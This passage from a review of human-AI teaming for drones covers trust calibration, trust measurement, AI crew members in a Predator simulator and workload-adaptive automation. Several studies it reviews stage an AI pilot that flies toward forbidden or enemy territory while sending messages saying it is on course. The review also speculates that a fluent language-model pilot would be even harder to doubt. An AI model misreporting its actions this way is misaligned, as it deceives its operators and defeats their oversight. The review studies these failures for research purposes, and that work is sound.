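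Ten teams had calibration training, which taught them that the agent was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they would need to be persistent with it. When the agent was slow to answer during practice, a researcher prompted them to resend the message. Another ten had coordination training, in which the agent demonstrated good timing by asking for and passing on information after 20 seconds instead of 60. The rest had ordinary training. In later missions the agent failed in various ways, such as repeatedly asking for information it already had, or flying towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

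After the last mission, teams with calibration training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other two groups did, but they did not handle the agent's failures better than teams with ordinary training. Teams with coordination training handled the failures better than the ordinary group and photographed targets faster, although their trust was not significantly higher.

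The researchers regard the steadier trust as a sign of good calibration, because the teams had expected failures and so did not overreact to them. But a high rating after several failures could equally mean that people excused an agent they should have doubted. Training had no significant effect on answers to a longer questionnaire about the agent's ability, integrity and goodwill, so the only evidence that trust changed comes from one question. Knowing what to send the agent and when seems to have mattered more for photographing the targets than having the right attitude to the agent.

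This kind of training also depends on knowing the failures in advance, which the researchers did because they had scripted the agent's mistakes. With a learning agent, engineers can warn operators only about the weaknesses they have found, and the next retraining may make those warnings out of date.

### Measuring trust during the mission

To correct trust in time, software or a supervisor has to know how much the operator trusts the agent at that moment. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked operators directly. Twenty-eight people in a simulation used four or eight drones to find tornado survivors in Houston and bring them supplies. During each 12-minute mission, they could press separate keys to raise, lower or keep their trust rating on a scale from 1 to 5. A prompt also appeared 30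 seconds after each rating.

The software recommended flight paths, and every three minutes it switched between good and poor ones without notifying the participants. A poor path might take the drone through smoke or outside the search area. Participants could accept or reject a recommendation with or without reading it first.

Participants accepted advice unread more often when they had reported higher trust, so the ratings did track behaviour. But they read 81 percent of the recommendations before answering, and rejected 96 of the 119 that they answered unread. There was therefore little danger of over-trust, and the researchers suspect that the missions weren't busy enough to make checking a burden. Trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with how many survivors participants found or supplied, perhaps for the same reason.

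Trust in the first three minutes averaged 2.98 after good recommendations and 2.66 after poor ones, and people whose mission began with poor recommendations later rejected more of the good ones. This looks like under-trust, though some of the rejections may have been sensible, because the software calculated each path from the drone's position at the time and didn't update it. A drone that accepted an old recommendation therefore had to fly back to where it had been.

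The method has a practical drawback too. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud.

Bodily signals can be used to measure trust without prompting the operator. The US programme Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which began in 2019, develops AI agents that fly fighter aircraft in close combat while the pilot attends to wider tasks. Its designers need to know whether pilots trust the agent enough to look away. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), test pilots made many flights in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses. The programme held a trust event in simulators in January 2023 and planned trust flights for later that year in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents had already flown with a safety pilot on board.

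DARPA describes the sensor readings only as clues to whether a pilot trusts the agent. Its announcement explains how the programme set out to measure trust, but it gives no trust scores and doesn't compare pilots' trust with the agents' performance, so it doesn't show whether that trust was well calibrated. DARPA does report that the agents' live flights differed in some ways from the simulations, so pilots who had learned what to expect in a simulator would have had to adjust too.

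Taylor lists the proposed signs of trust as heart rate, skin response, eye movements, how often the pilot took over, and how much attention the pilot gave to other tasks. Heart rate and skin response are hard to interpret in a cockpit because sharp turns strain the body whether or not the pilot trusts the agent. Takeovers and attention to other tasks are closer to what the designers want to know.

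SoarTech also tried out a virtual-reality display for pilots that showed how the agent judged its own position, an outside estimate of its chance of success over the next 30 seconds, and a warning before hard manoeuvres. Pilots found the agent's own judgement useful, and some wanted to see it only when things were going badly, which fits Okamura and Yamada's principle of giving a cue only when trust needs correcting. The chance of success was hard to compute. The agent also reassessed its situation several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display down for people to follow it. These were early findings without published numbers.

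### Promises and reduced autonomy

Researchers call attempts to restore damaged trust "trust repair", and most have relied on words, such as apologies, explanations and promises. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested whether a promise works better when the agent also gives up some of its authority.

Thirty people each led a simulated rescue team with two robots that followed hand-written rules. These were ground robots, so the study applies to drones only indirectly. One robot searched on its own, and the other helped whoever the participant chose. About four minutes in, the searching robot ordered the helper to assist it without asking the participant, then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also became less assertive, recommending actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the participant forbid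 it to use the helper.

| Average trust score | Before the breach | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and reduced autonomy | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups, and the difference between the repairs was not statistically significant. With 15 people in each group and such variable scores, the study had little chance of detecting anything but a large difference. By a rough calculation, the true difference would need to be about 12 points for a test to detect it 80% of the time. Every participant received a promise, so the study can't show whether promising is better than doing nothing.

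The breach may have been too mild to need repair. Trust dropped by only two points in one group and six in the other, and one participant thought the robots had "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". Six of the 15 people with the new button never pressed it. Others complained that they couldn't keep track of the robots in a crowded chat window. That problem lasted for the whole mission, so it could explain why trust kept falling after the promise.

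Promises are a doubtful way to repair trust in a learning agent. A policy with frozen weights will make the same mistake in the same situation, whatever message the software displays. If the message restores the operator's trust, the operator will over-trust the agent. But a promise to ask first can be reliable, because engineers can enforce it outside the learned policy. This is a good argument for reducing autonomy after an error, even though Kroon found no benefit in the trust scores.

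### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that repairing trust is too narrow an aim. Trust rises and falls during a mission even when nobody has made a mistake, and the amount of trust a task requires also changes. They want teams to aim for sufficient trust, which they call "satisficing". Teams can do this by raising trust or by lowering the amount the task requires, usually by giving the operator more control. Webb and Hunt also favour reducing trust when the agent is poorly suited to the job.

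An operator may be comfortable letting an agent fly along an open road but not within two metres of a live wire. Trust repair would mean persuading the operator that the agent is safe near wires. Under Webb and Hunt's approach, the agent could instead fly to the wire by itself and wait there for approval of each movement. The operator's existing trust is then enough, because the operator checks the risky part. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams decide before the mission which conditions will change the agent's level of autonomy. They also want people to keep the decisions that involve moral judgement, such as whether a robot should abandon its search to help a civilian.

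In Kroon's study, reducing the robot's autonomy did not restore trust, but it may have lowered the amount of trust needed, which a trust questionnaire cannot measure. A better test would be whether participants still let the robot do the jobs it was good at.

Webb and Hunt offer a framework but no experiment that tests all of it. Their idea of sufficiency needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Operator A in the table of 100 pictures had more than enough trust to cooperate with the agent and passed on 16 of its 20 errors. Operators trust an agent enough when they hand over the tasks it does better than they do, and too much when they also hand over the tasks it does worse. Setting either limit requires an estimate of the agent's reliability in the current conditions, which the warnings and the uncertainty displays also lacked.

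When an operator supervising several drones takes back control of one, the operator needs to trust that drone less but the others more, because there is less time to watch them.

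## Drone crews with an AI member

The operators described so far mostly work alone with their agents, but larger remotely piloted aircraft often have a crew. An AI member of that crew has to keep several people informed while doing its own job. Much of the evidence on whether software can do this comes from a long series of experiments that Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese, Christopher Myers and their colleagues have run on one simulator in Arizona.

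### Three seats and one photograph

The simulator is based on the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator aircraft. A crew of three usually has 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed and altitude at each target. The pilot sets the heading, speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and judges whether each picture is good enough.

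*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the best order of messages for a target. The navigator sends the pilot the limits, the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, so that the aircraft can move on. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (Bibyk, Blaha and Myers, 2021) gives an example of a navigator's message, "s 200-500 a 1000-2000 r 5", which means a speed of 200 to 500 knots, an altitude of 1,000 to 2,000 feet, and a photograph from within 5 nautical miles of the target.

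These messages have to arrive early, because the photographer can't get a good picture while the aircraft is still changing speed or altitude. At 200 knots, an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles in 90 seconds. When Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews who talked with ten who typed, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. A pilot who has to ask for the altitude would lose about 21 of the 90 seconds before both the question and the answer were opened, not counting the typing. Crews therefore do better when members offer information before anyone asks, which the researchers call pushing, than when members have to ask for it, which they call pulling.

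The researchers measure the timing at each target with a ratio:

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

*I* is the time when the navigator passes on the limits, *N* the time when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* the time when the photographer reports a good picture. If the limits arrive 120 seconds before the report and the negotiation happens 60 seconds before it, κ is 2. If the negotiation happens at the same time but the limits arrive 30 seconds before the report, κ is 0.5. Any value below 1 means that the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the limits.

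### A pilot people thought was software

Before their software pilot was ready, Cooke and colleagues tested how people behave when they believe a human pilot is a machine. Twenty crews flew with a human pilot whom the other members couldn't see, and the researchers told half of the crews that the pilot was a computer. Average scores were almost the same, at 256 out of 1,000 for the crews told this and 259 for the others. People who thought they had a software pilot rated the pilot more highly and reported less workload by the last mission.

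They also gave the pilot and each other more suggestions, 696 against 511, which the researchers interpret as a need to control the machine. This is weak evidence, because the average difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.45). Afterwards, 90 percent said yes when asked whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human. The researchers concede that the question may have given participants the idea, so it is unclear how many had believed the pilot was a machine.

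### Novice, expert and synthetic pilots

The main experiment had 70 volunteers in 30 crews. Ten crews flew with a novice human pilot, and ten with a researcher who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time. The other ten flew with the synthetic pilot, a program with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It runs on ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, and is largely hand-built, so it isn't a learning agent like the racing policies.

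| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates offered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

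Cooke and colleagues report scores but not the number of targets photographed. A crew starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses some for alarms, missed targets and, most heavily, a slow rate of good photographs. The efficiency score falls with each second spent near a target and with each bad or missed picture. The 119-point gap between expert and synthetic crews could therefore come from two more minutes at each target, more missed pictures, or some of both.

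In the journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) found that crews with a synthetic pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice pilot. The 44-point difference was not significant. However, the synthetic pilot stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers replaced those crew scores with statistical estimates. This probably makes the synthetic pilot look better than it was, because a crew whose pilot goes silent would normally do badly. The researchers concluded that software could become a full crew member but needed to get better at working in a team.

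The synthetic pilot's own scores support this conclusion. In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, it had averaged 889, well above the human average of 767. With people in those seats it averaged 608, and its results varied about three times as much as the novices' did. It could already fly the aircraft, but the volunteers sent messages that were late, incomplete or oddly worded, and the simple software presumably did not.

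### Why the crews became rigid

The expert's crews exchanged the most unprompted updates and were the only group whose mission scores improved with practice. The expert asked for the next target's limits early and passed on news without being asked, and the other two members began to do the same. The researchers call this entrainment, meaning that one member's timing changes how the whole crew communicates. The coordination training described in the previous section uses the same effect.

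The synthetic pilot had the opposite influence. Cooke and colleagues describe its crews as pulling information more than pushing it, but their counts only partly fit this description, and "quiet" seems more accurate. These crews repeated more requests and offered fewer updates, but they asked about each other's status least, 5.5 times in the first mission against 14.2 for the novice crews and 17.9 for the expert's crews. In the other two groups, members asked fewer questions with practice as they learned what the others needed, but this didn't happen in crews with the synthetic pilot.

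To measure rigidity, the researchers recorded whether each member sent a message in each minute of a mission, then looked for repeated patterns. Their measure, determinism, is the share of matching moments that belong to a longer repeated sequence. Suppose only one member writes in each minute. If the order is navigator, pilot, photographer, navigator, pilot, photographer, the second half repeats the first, so all the matches belong to one sequence and determinism is 100 percent. If the order is navigator, pilot, photographer, pilot, navigator, photographer, each member still writes twice, but none of the matches belong to a longer sequence, so determinism is 0.

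In three example crews, determinism was 52 percent with the synthetic pilot, 47 percent with the expert and 34 percent with a novice. Across all the crews, those with the synthetic pilot were the most rigid and those with a novice the least stable. The expert's crews fell in between and did best. A crew needs a routine, but it also has to depart from it when a new target appears. Silent minutes also count as matching, however, so a crew can appear rigid because it has stopped talking. In the example crew with the synthetic pilot, the high value came partly from minutes in which nobody wrote anything.

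The instructions also made communication less flexible. The synthetic pilot couldn't combine information from several messages, so the researchers told all 30 crews to put everything about a target into one message. Bibyk and colleagues compared these crews with earlier ones that had no such instruction. About 90 percent of the instructed navigators' messages covered all the limits, even where some did not apply, compared with 40 to 50 percent among crews who talked. Nearly all the instructed navigators also gave speed, altitude and radius in that order, as in the example they had seen. Earlier crews had chosen their own orders, usually in the first mission. All 30 crews had the same instruction, so it doesn't explain the differences between the three kinds of pilot, but the novice crews may have been a weaker comparison than people left to talk as they liked.

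### Staged failures

Crews also faced surprises, such as a new target during a mission. The odds of handling one were about four times as high for crews with the expert as for those with a novice, and about seven times as high as for those with the synthetic pilot. The novice and synthetic groups did not differ significantly.

In later experiments, a hidden researcher imitated the synthetic pilot, which made it possible to stage the pilot's failures. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reported on 22 crews, each made up of two volunteers and the hidden pilot. Each crew flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. In some missions a display failed, and the crew had 400 seconds to share the missing information and take a good photograph. In others the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew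 needed, and the volunteers had to keep sending the correct information. Near the end of the last mission, in a simulated cyber-attack, the aircraft flew towards a forbidden area while the pilot sent messages denying it.

Crews overcame about 65 percent of the display failures and 64 percent of the pilot's errors, but only nine of the 22 crews (41 percent) reported the diversion. During training, the researchers had shown the navigators the place the aircraft was diverted to and told them what to do. A failed display is easy to notice because something is missing. During the attack, the pilot's messages looked normal and the only sign of trouble was the aircraft's position, so a crew that relied on the chat could easily miss it. Over the ten missions, crews got better at handling failed displays but worse at handling the pilot's errors.

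Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied communication in the 30 crews whose trust training the previous section described. Each crew flew a normal mission and then four with staged failures. Volunteers offered more information unasked during the failures, and the navigator offered the pilot the most. The hidden pilot never offered any, because the script did not allow it. Trust in the pilot fell at the same time, so unprompted messages are a poor measure of trust in an agent, although Bhatti and colleagues hoped to use them as one. Some of the messages may also have been reactions to the failures, and since the normal mission always came first, practice could account for part of the increase.

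How trust changed between the two people is less clear. Bhatti and colleagues report in their results that the navigator trusted the photographer less once the failures began, but they say in their discussion that trust between the human members tended to rise.

### Trust in crews that do badly

McNeese and colleagues gave their 22 crews a trust questionnaire after each of the two sessions. Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale, and trust within the whole crew fell from 3.24 to 2.35, but the overall test of the change between sessions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The researchers suggest that bad experiences in the first session carried over into the second. A simpler possibility is that trust dropped suddenly at the end, instead of gradually over two weeks, because people filled in the second questionnaire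 soon after the pilot had flown towards forbidden territory and denied it.

The researchers sorted 20 of the crews into low, medium and high performers and concluded that the low performers trusted the pilot least. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) repeats this conclusion, but the evidence for it in the 2019 paper comes from one question out of 25. Low performers were less willing to tell the pilot about their own mistakes, averaging 3.31 against 4.35 for medium performers. High performers averaged 3.79, which did not differ significantly from either group. Comparing three pairs of groups on 25 questions gives 75 possible comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance even if the groups were the same.

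The evidence is stronger that the groups differed in how much the volunteers trusted each other, since five of the six questions on which the groups differed were about the other human. For example, low performers agreed more strongly that they wished they could keep an eye on their human partner (4.00 against 2.50 for high performers). Poor trust may have made those crews perform worse, or poor results may have made people doubt each other, and it isn't clear from the study which happened. In either case, repairing trust in the agent alone would probably not have fixed the low-performing crews.

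### What a hidden human can show

If a hidden person plays the agent, researchers can study a crew before anyone can build the agent itself. Every crew gets the same error at the same point in the mission, so differences in how they respond come from the people. The method suits questions such as whether a crew notices a false report, or whether earlier messages from one member make the others speak up sooner.

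Using a hidden human pilot to imitate an agent can't show how often a real agent would fail, or in what way. No one scripted the four missions in which the synthetic pilot went silent, and its large drop in performance with human partners appeared only when the real program flew with people. The hidden pilots in the later studies imitated that one program, including its small vocabulary, so their results describe how people respond to software of that kind. They also followed a fixed script, whereas a learning agent may fail in a new place after each retraining. The volunteers' beliefs matter too, since many in the earlier experiment said they had suspected that the pilot was a person.

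The same limits apply to a study that used a robot other than a drone. In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) had pairs of volunteers search a simulated burning building for victims, one as mission commander and the other as safety officer. The third member, the navigator, was either a robot or a researcher posing as a volunteer. The robot existed only in the simulation, and a researcher behind a curtain chose its directions from a list of recordings. Both navigators had the same advice and gave it only when asked.

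Commanders trusted the robot navigator significantly less than the human one, while safety officers, who dealt with the navigator less, showed no significant difference. Crews found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The robot may still have hurt performance, since a rough calculation from the published test gives a range from about 0.25 more victims found with the robot to about 1.25 fewer. The study had only 21 or 22 crews (the paper gives both numbers).

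Crews also spent longer stopped to discuss what to do next when they worked with the robot, 6.2 seconds compared with 1.0. At their usual pace they found a victim about every 38 seconds, so the extra discussion time would account for only about a quarter of the gap in victims found. Recordings of brain activity showed slightly more synchrony between the two volunteers when they worked with the robot, but the differences were around 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers did not correct for testing many sites and frequencies.

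The advice was the same, so worse directions can't explain the commanders' lower trust in the robot. Their lower trust may reflect familiarity rather than distrust of robots as such. Before the searches, the volunteers had spent five to ten minutes planning a picnic with the researcher who played the human navigator, but they had no similar introduction to the robot. A drone crew might likewise trust a new human colleague more than a new agent just because the crew had eaten lunch with the colleague.

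### Language models as crew members

Language models could remove some of the synthetic pilot's limits. A current model can read misspelled messages and combine information from several messages, so a crew would probably not need to use templates or put everything in one message. Language models can also operate a real drone. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), models from five companies each received one message telling them to take off, roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, move one metre that way and land. Each model succeeded at least once with each of two aircraft, in twenty attempts in all, and a sixth model succeeded with one aircraft on its fifth attempt. The test used a single instruction and no crew, so it does not show whether a model would tell a photographer about a change of altitude before the photographer asked.

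Another experiment tested an agent that gave advice without being asked, though to one operator instead of a crew. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), the agent suggested actions to a person in charge of several drones and sent messages about drones that were stuck. Participants were generally pleased with the advice and estimated that they could manage, on average, 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. The difference was significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the expected direction (p = 0.039, or about 0.08 with the usual two-sided test).

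Neither experiment shows that newer agents fix the crews' communication problems. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) still lists the integration of autonomous systems among the key challenges for crews that run ships from a distance. This review covers 51 publications from 2010 to 2025, so it is a limited guide to the latest models. Understanding messages better would help with the repeated requests, but the expert's crews did well mainly because information arrived before anyone needed it. To provide information that early, an agent has to keep track of what each person already knows and what they will have to do next.

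The Arizona simulator could test this directly, with a language model as the pilot and the same counts of updates and requests. The test should include the false report about the aircraft's course. Most crews missed the diversion when the pilot wrote in short, stilted phrases, and they might find it even harder to doubt a fluent pilot that could give a plausible reason for the new heading.

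## Agents that adjust to the operator's workload and trust

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work in response to the operator or the situation. On the pothole flight, an adaptive agent could have detected that the operator had stopped checking its marks, and asked the operator to check them when the rain began. Such software repeatedly senses something about the operator or the mission, estimates the operator's workload or trust, chooses a change, and observes the effect. The change may be to take over a task, hand one back, delay a message or explain more.

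### What sets off a change

An event such as a low battery, a loss of satellite positioning or a set time can trigger the change. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in which people flew a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engines. Some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the session, and afterwards found significantly more of the automation's errors than those who had never monitored by hand. Operators can learn to expect this kind of trigger, and it needs no sensors, but it occurs whether they are bored, exhausted or coping well.

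The operator's performance is closer to what matters, but it doesn't show whether the operator needs more work or less. Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, treat performance as a bell-shaped function of load. Leaving out a scaling constant,

performance = *e*^(−(*S* − μ)² / 2σ²)

where *S* is the operator's load, μ is the load at which the operator works best, and σ sets how gently performance falls on either side. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, performance is 0.61 at a load of 2 and also at a load of 4, although the operator at 2 needs more to do and the operator at 4 needs less. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, add that a performance score gives no clue to the right kind of help. If an operator is talking on the radio while alarms sound, showing the alarms on the screen would help more than automating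 the flying.

Bodily signals can at least separate overload from underload. Software can also act on a model of the operator that predicts what they will do or need next. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with one drone and one ground robot. It records what a rescue operator looks at, decides and does, so that software can infer the operator's goal. So far the team has demonstrated the simulator on an example mission, and the adaptive help is still planned.

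### A system that takes over neglected tasks

Heard and colleagues built a complete system that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts to it, and tested it on a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Participants did the same four tasks as in the laboratory study behind the Fort Campbell workload estimates (tracking with a joystick, monitoring lights and gauges, managing fuel, and using the radio), again walking between screens. The workload switched between heavy, light and normal every 7.5 minutes over a 52.5-minute session.

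Neural networks estimated workload from bodily signals, speech and room noise, as at Fort Campbell, and another network predicted performance a minute ahead. The software could then automate tasks the participant wasn't working on and change how messages arrived. If the participant's hearing or speech was already loaded, the software delayed an audible alarm for five seconds, then showed it only on the screen if the load hadn't dropped. At times it let people change the radio frequency by speaking, which saved them the walk.

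Ten people worked without adaptive help. Eight others had both kinds of help for half of the session and only one kind for the other half, so just four people tried each kind alone. These are the results under heavy load:

| | No help | Automation | Message changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Time with fuel in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
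| Lights and gauges reset in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Seconds to answer the radio | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Heard and colleagues concluded that adaptation improved performance because the best result on each task came from one of the adaptive conditions. But three of the four conditions were adaptive, so one of them would have the best result three times out of four by chance. The fairest comparison is between no help and message changes, because these two groups did the same tasks, while automated tasks drop out of the overall score. The gain from message changes was 0.16, but part of it came from the staged speech recognition, which only detected that someone was speaking and assumed that the frequency was correct.

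People who had adaptive help also rated the heavy periods as less demanding (15.2 against 18.7 on a scale from 6 to 30). In the light periods their estimated workload hardly rose, because the software could hand back the joystick task but couldn't create radio calls for them to answer.

### Switching back and forth

An agent that takes over whenever a number crosses a threshold will keep switching on and off if the number hovers there. The operator then has to keep checking which tasks are still theirs, which adds to their workload. Heard and colleagues used two thresholds to prevent this. Automation came on when predicted performance fell below 0.70 and went off only when the prediction rose above 0.85. If four successive predictions were 0.71, 0.69, 0.72 and 0.68, a single threshold at 0.70 would switch the automation on, off and on again within fifteen seconds, while the two thresholds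 would switch it on once and leave it on.

The gap between the thresholds also has to be wider than the effect of the help. If the prediction is 0.66 for an operator working alone and 0.88 with help, the software turns the automation on, the prediction passes 0.85, the automation turns off, and the cycle repeats. This system returned all the tasks at once, and handing them back one at a time would make each step smaller.

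Three overload estimates in a row could also turn the automation on, and three underload estimates in a row could turn it off. An idle operator who is performing badly can therefore meet the conditions for turning it both on and off. The researchers required three estimates so that the automation would not react to every one. But each estimate used the last thirty seconds of signals, so three successive estimates shared twenty seconds of data, and one burst of noise in the room could distort all three. Three falsely high estimates in a row could therefore occur more often than once in a thousand tries, the rate if one estimate in ten were falsely high and the errors were independent.

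Waiting longer between adjustments would filter out more noise but delay the help. Heard and colleagues point out that if the software reconsidered only every five minutes, an operator could be overloaded for five minutes before anything changed. They expect the best interval to depend on the task.

### Adding and removing drones

Software can also adjust the number of drones. Afergan, Peck and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload*, had twelve people guide between three and seven simulated drones to targets while avoiding moving no-fly zones. Sensors on the forehead used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which changes as people hold more in memory. The software first learned to tell apart each person's signals during easy and hard versions of a memory game. During the flights, it added a drone when the signal resembled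 the one from the easy version and removed one when it resembled the one from the hard version.

When the software adapted the number of drones, an average of 3.25 drones per participant entered a no-fly zone on the way to a target in ten minutes, 35 percent fewer than the 5 when it added and removed drones at random. Participants guided about the same number of drones safely to their targets in both conditions. The average number of drones in the air was also similar (4.41 against 4.69), so having fewer drones to manage can't explain much of the improvement. However, the experiment had no condition with a constant number of drones, so it does not show that adapting the number is better than keeping it constant. The random changes may themselves have disrupted participants.

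To reduce the effect of noise, Afergan and colleagues had the software act only when its confidence, averaged over eight seconds, was above 80 percent. The software removed only drones with no obstacle in their path, because people in a pilot test found it disruptive when a drone that needed attention disappeared. To limit surprise, the researchers also told participants to expect drones to come and go, as if other operators were passing them on.

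After each change, the software waited 20 seconds to spare participants from rapid switching. That may be too short, because each workload estimate covered the previous 25 seconds. The first decision after the pause could still rest partly on signals from before the change, so the software might remove a second drone when removing one was enough. In the clips Hunt and colleagues showed, people also kept rating their workload as high after a small decrease in drones. If brain signals lag in the same way, the delay would be longer.

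Ten years later, Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, proposed using the same kind of signal to simplify the display of a swarm. One display had the operator match individual drones to individual tasks. The other showed drones and tasks as a heat map, so the operator could assign groups of drones to groups of tasks. The only participant was one of the researchers. Activity tended to rise in a region at the front left of the brain associated with mental workload, but the test did not establish which display was easier. The researchers left making the display respond to the signal for later work. They warn that software would have to learn each operator's signals separately, which takes more data than most workplaces could collect.

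### Moving work between people

When several operators share a fleet, software can move work from one to another. Jo and colleagues tested this with 16 pairs of people who watched camera views from six ground robots and clicked on views that contained an abnormal object. A correct click earned one point and a wrong click lost three. Each run had three 100-second rounds, and in the adaptive conditions a policy trained with reinforcement learning set how many views each person would watch in the next round.

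The policy was trained on simulated operators whose performance followed the bell curve. With the same μ and σ as before, an operator with a load of 5 performs at 0.14 and a colleague with a load of 2 at 0.61, a total of 0.75. If the software moves one camera view from the first operator to the second and this shifts each load by one, the loads become 4 and 3 and the total rises to 1.61.

Pairs with a fixed split averaged 372 points. The average was 376 when the policy used participants' own ratings of their load, 404 when it used bodily signals, and 402 when it used both. Jo and colleagues weighted the two sources equally to protect against faulty sensors and against operators who might exaggerate their load to get less work. The differences were significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10 but not at the usual 0.05 (p = 0.0995).

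In another condition, the two people agreed on a split before they started and kept to it. They scored 2.8 percent above their average across all conditions, while the best adaptive version that asked for consent scored 3.7 percent above it. A short conversation may therefore help nearly as much as the sensors, at least in a five-minute task.

The scores show no benefit from asking for consent, although the study recommends it and it should reduce surprise. In the three pairs of conditions that differed only in consent, teams averaged 0.99 of their usual score with it and 1.01 without it. The requests came in the breaks between rounds, but during a real flight they would interrupt an operator who was already overloaded.

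Zhang and colleagues studied when operators would want to hand over authority to automation. Ten people with drone experience watched videos of 6 and 12 simulated drones delivering packages. For each of five stages of the delivery, they rated who should do the work, from 0 (only the operator) to 100 (only the automation). Average ratings ranged from 66 for the delivery itself to 84 for departure and flight. Those who trusted the automation more wanted it to do more of the work in the last three stages, from departure to return. Workload did not predict their preference in any stage.

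If this holds in practice, operators may refuse help from an agent that offers it whenever workload is high. But the evidence is weak. Nobody was flying, and the workload ratings for 6 and 12 drones did not differ significantly, so the study was a poor test of workload. The analysis also treated the two ratings from each person as if they came from different people, which makes the effect of trust look more certain than it is.

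### Learning when to help from recordings

Engineers can train a policy on recordings of earlier sessions instead of writing rules for when the agent should step in. Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, using data from nine people doing the same four aircraft tasks that Heard and colleagues used. The reward penalised out-of-range gauges and other errors, idleness in the person, and any use of automation, so that the policy would not take over everything.

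Off-policy evaluation uses recordings to estimate how well a new policy would do, without trying it on anyone. In a test on Lunar Lander, the method correctly ranked three agents with different inputs, which scored 231, 94 and −15 when they played. However, its estimates (8,955, 8,951 and 8,948) were far from the real scores.

For the aircraft tasks, the method rated a policy given only the workload estimate slightly below a random policy. Policies with task information did better, and adding bodily signals helped a little. This weakens the case for systems that act on workload alone, though part of the reason may be that the reward consisted mostly of task results, which the task information describes directly.

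Nineteen people then completed two 52.5-minute sessions. In one, a rule-based agent automated a task whenever the estimated workload was too high. In the other, the trained policy replaced that agent, with its weights either frozen or still changing during the session.

| | Rules | Trained, frozen | Trained, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error (pixels) | 26.2 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| Lights and gauges missed | 19.5% | 15.6% | 26.6% |
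| Fuel failures | 5.4% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Radio failures | 24.4% | 25.5% | 18.1% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Trust, rated during the session (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| "The AI works reliably", rated afterwards (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |

The frozen policy was better than the rules at tracking and quicker to respond to lights and gauges, but worse at managing fuel. Fuel levels change slowly, and the researchers suspect that the trained agents neglected them under heavy load. The policy that kept learning was best at the radio and worst at the lights and gauges, and people reported the highest workload with it. Singh and colleagues conclude that the frozen policy was consistently rated best for trust, workload and teamwork, but that holds only for ratings given during the sessions. Afterwards, people rated the policy that kept learning as the most reliable, although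 it had missed the most alarms. Only about ten people tried each trained version, so the small differences mean little.

### Trust as a hidden variable

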